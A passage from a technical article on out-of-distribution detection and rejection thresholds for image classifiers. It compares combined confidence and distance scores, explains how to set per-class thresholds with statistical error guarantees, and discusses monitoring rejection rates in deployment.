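| Scenery (Places) | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 |

Across the eight OOD datasets, the sum was best on five and worse than plain softmax confidence on the other three. SIRC improved less on softmax confidence but was at most slightly worse. The sum is optimal when its second term is the density ratio, and a residual is only a rough substitute for that ratio. If the second score is unreliable, as the "none of the above" score can be when features collapse, SIRC's product is probably the safer choice.

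Training on outliers did not always give a better second score. With CIFAR-100 as familiar data and random web images among the training outliers, a version that learned the density ratio had an area of 0.289 on house numbers, against 0.204 for the sum with the residual (lower is better). On textures it did better than the residual, at 0.249 against 0.461.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, set a separate threshold for each of the two scores. The classifier answers only if the input passes both. They measure success by the F1 score, which combines the share of given answers that are correct with the share of familiar inputs that get a correct answer.

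| F1 (%) | CIFAR-100, near OOD | CIFAR-100, far OOD | ImageNet, near OOD | ImageNet, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence alone | 67.4 | 57.0 | 70.6 | 79.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 56.2 | 47.8 | 68.6 | 78.1 |
| Softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance | 67.4 | 57.2 | 70.6 | 79.3 |
| Softmax confidence and the best second score | 67.7 | 59.2 | 70.7 | 79.6 |

No second score added more than 0.3 points for near OOD inputs. The gains are upper limits, because Li and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data. Either threshold can be switched off, so a rule with two thresholds tuned on the test data can't score worse there than a rule with one.

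Their results were less encouraging when they chose the thresholds beforehand. They tuned both thresholds on a mixture of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images, then used them on a mixture of CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits. The F1 score was 26.0%, compared with 24.4% for softmax confidence alone. Tuning the thresholds on the digits themselves would have raised it to 31.9%, a difference of 5.9 points, which is several times the gain from adding the second score.

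Using distance can also make a classifier's mistakes harder to detect when all inputs are familiar. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and compared scores for detecting its mistakes. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.923, and the distance to the predicted class's centre had 0.822. A logistic regression that combined the distance with confidence and entropy reached only 0.881, so including the distance made detection worse than using confidence alone. This was one training run on one dataset, and the centres were averages computed after training, but the result agrees with what Xia and Bouganis found for other scores that don't use softmax.

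Part of the trouble may be that distance to a class centre doesn't reflect where the classifier's mistakes lie. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma to mistakes instead of outliers. The best score is then the density of correctly classified inputs divided by the density of misclassified ones. They estimate this ratio by comparing an input's distance to training inputs the classifier gets right with its distance to those it gets wrong. They also recommend adding a logit-based score to the distance.

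A score that detects OOD inputs poorly can still be useful for rejection. *MOOD* (2026) evaluates detectors for models that predict the properties of materials. The detectors' average AUROC was close to that of guessing, but for every detector, rejecting the highest-scoring inputs reduced the prediction error in most settings. An AUROC for OOD inputs therefore can't replace a risk–coverage curve on the mixture of inputs the classifier will face.

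### Setting the slot constant

To keep 95% of familiar inputs under the highest-output rule, $\lambda$ can be set to the nearest-centre distance that 5% of familiar inputs not used in training exceed. Training inputs would usually give too small a $\lambda$, because training has pulled them toward their centres and new inputs tend to lie farther out. For a rule based on $p_0$, the same procedure works with the soft minimum distance.

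This value of $\lambda$ can differ from the one used in training, but changing it also changes $p_0$, so anyone who uses $p_0$ as a probability has to recalibrate it.

The held-out inputs are a sample, so the true rejection rate will differ somewhat from 5%. If the set has $n$ inputs and the intended rate is $r$, the standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

A measured rate of 5% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points with 250 inputs, 0.7 with 1,000 and 0.2 with 10,000. With 1,000 inputs, the true rate is therefore probably between 3.6% and 6.4%.

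One constant for all classes works badly if some clusters are wider than others. In the earlier case with 512 features, the classifier rejected more than nine in ten familiar inputs from a class whose spread was only 10% larger than the rest. Giving each class its own constant $\lambda_k$ fixes this. The classifier finds the nearest centre as before, then compares the distance with that class's constant. To set the constants, the held-out inputs should be grouped by *predicted* class, since the true class is unknown in use.

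Using a separate constant for each class requires more data. With 50 held-out inputs per class, each class's rejection rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Classes with few examples can share a constant with other classes of similar spread.

To control the error rate instead of the rejection rate, one can choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee, as Gogulapati did. For each candidate threshold, one counts the wrong answers among the accepted held-out inputs and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest true error rate still compatible with that count at a chosen confidence level. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will look good by chance, so each bound needs a higher confidence level.

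Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size and required 95% confidence in all the error bounds at once. Under this requirement, a rule that accepts 200 held-out images with no mistakes has an upper bound of 4.3% on its error rate, and one mistake raises the bound to 5.5%. This helps explain why neither the distance nor the combined score could guarantee an error rate below 5% with 250 images. With 1,000 images, the entropy score met the target and accepted 84.8% of test images, with an actual error rate of 2.1%. The combined score accepted 80.6%.

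This guarantee holds only if later inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, so it doesn't cover OOD inputs at all.

### Watching the rejection rate in use

The rejection rate is easy to track once the classifier is in use, because measuring it requires no labels. With 1,000 held-out inputs and 1,000 inputs a day, the held-out and daily rejection rates each have a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 1 point. A rise from 5% to 6% on a single day may therefore be chance, but a rise to 9% almost certainly isn't.

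The rejection rate can rise because the inputs have changed, even when the classifier's answers would still be right. Heng and Soh give the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats that later receives paintings of cats, for which "cat" is still the right answer. A new camera or different lighting can have the same effect. In the case with 512 features and $\lambda=282$, if every feature shifts by a fifth of its standard deviation, the average distance grows only from 256 to 266, but the rejection rate triples, from between 5% and 6% to about 17%. If the other centres are far away, the nearest centre stays the same, and the answers would have been as accurate as before without rejection.

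The rejection rate alone doesn't show whether the cause is such drift or an influx of OOD inputs, so somebody has to label a random sample of the rejected inputs. If most of them belong to known classes and the classifier would have labelled them correctly, the remedy is to set $\lambda$ again on recent familiar data, or to retrain. If most belong to no known class, the slot is mostly rejecting the inputs it should.

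A steady rejection rate does not prove safety either. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the threshold rejects 5% of familiar inputs and 74.1% of OOD ones. An overall rejection rate of 7.9% would then mean that about 4.2% of all inputs are OOD, as are 1.2% of those answered. But the threshold rejects only 19.5% of near-OOD inputs. If all the OOD inputs were of this kind, the same 7.9% rate would mean that 20% of all inputs are OOD, as are 17.5% of those answered. If OOD inputs landed near the centres exactly as often as familiar ones do, the rate would stay at 5% however many arrived.

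No threshold set on familiar data can rule this out. Such data show how familiar inputs are spread around the centres, and so what share of them the classifier will accept, but not where OOD inputs will land or how many will arrive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes the underlying problem, which is that feature distances show whether an input's features are unusual, not whether the input comes from another distribution.

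Franc and colleagues prove a general version of this. No algorithm that learns only from familiar data is guaranteed to get close to the best rule for every possible OOD distribution, however much data it has. The only exception is the trivial case where there is nothing to choose between.

Inputs collected in use can supply what is missing. If a share $q$ of them is OOD, the density of inputs in use divided by the density of familiar inputs is

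$$(1-q)+q\,\frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)}$$

A classifier trained to tell the two collections apart can estimate this ratio without labels for individual inputs. On inputs that are certain not to be OOD, the ratio equals $1-q$, which gives $q$ and then the density ratio for every other input. Narasimhan and colleagues use this calculation, and Franc and colleagues also learn from such an unlabelled mixture. Harmless drift can cause errors, though, because drifted familiar inputs also differ from the original collection.

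The most direct check is to have a person label a random sample of the accepted inputs. If none of 300 sampled inputs is OOD, then with 95% confidence OOD inputs make up less than 1% of those accepted during that period. The next month's inputs may differ, so the check has to be repeated.
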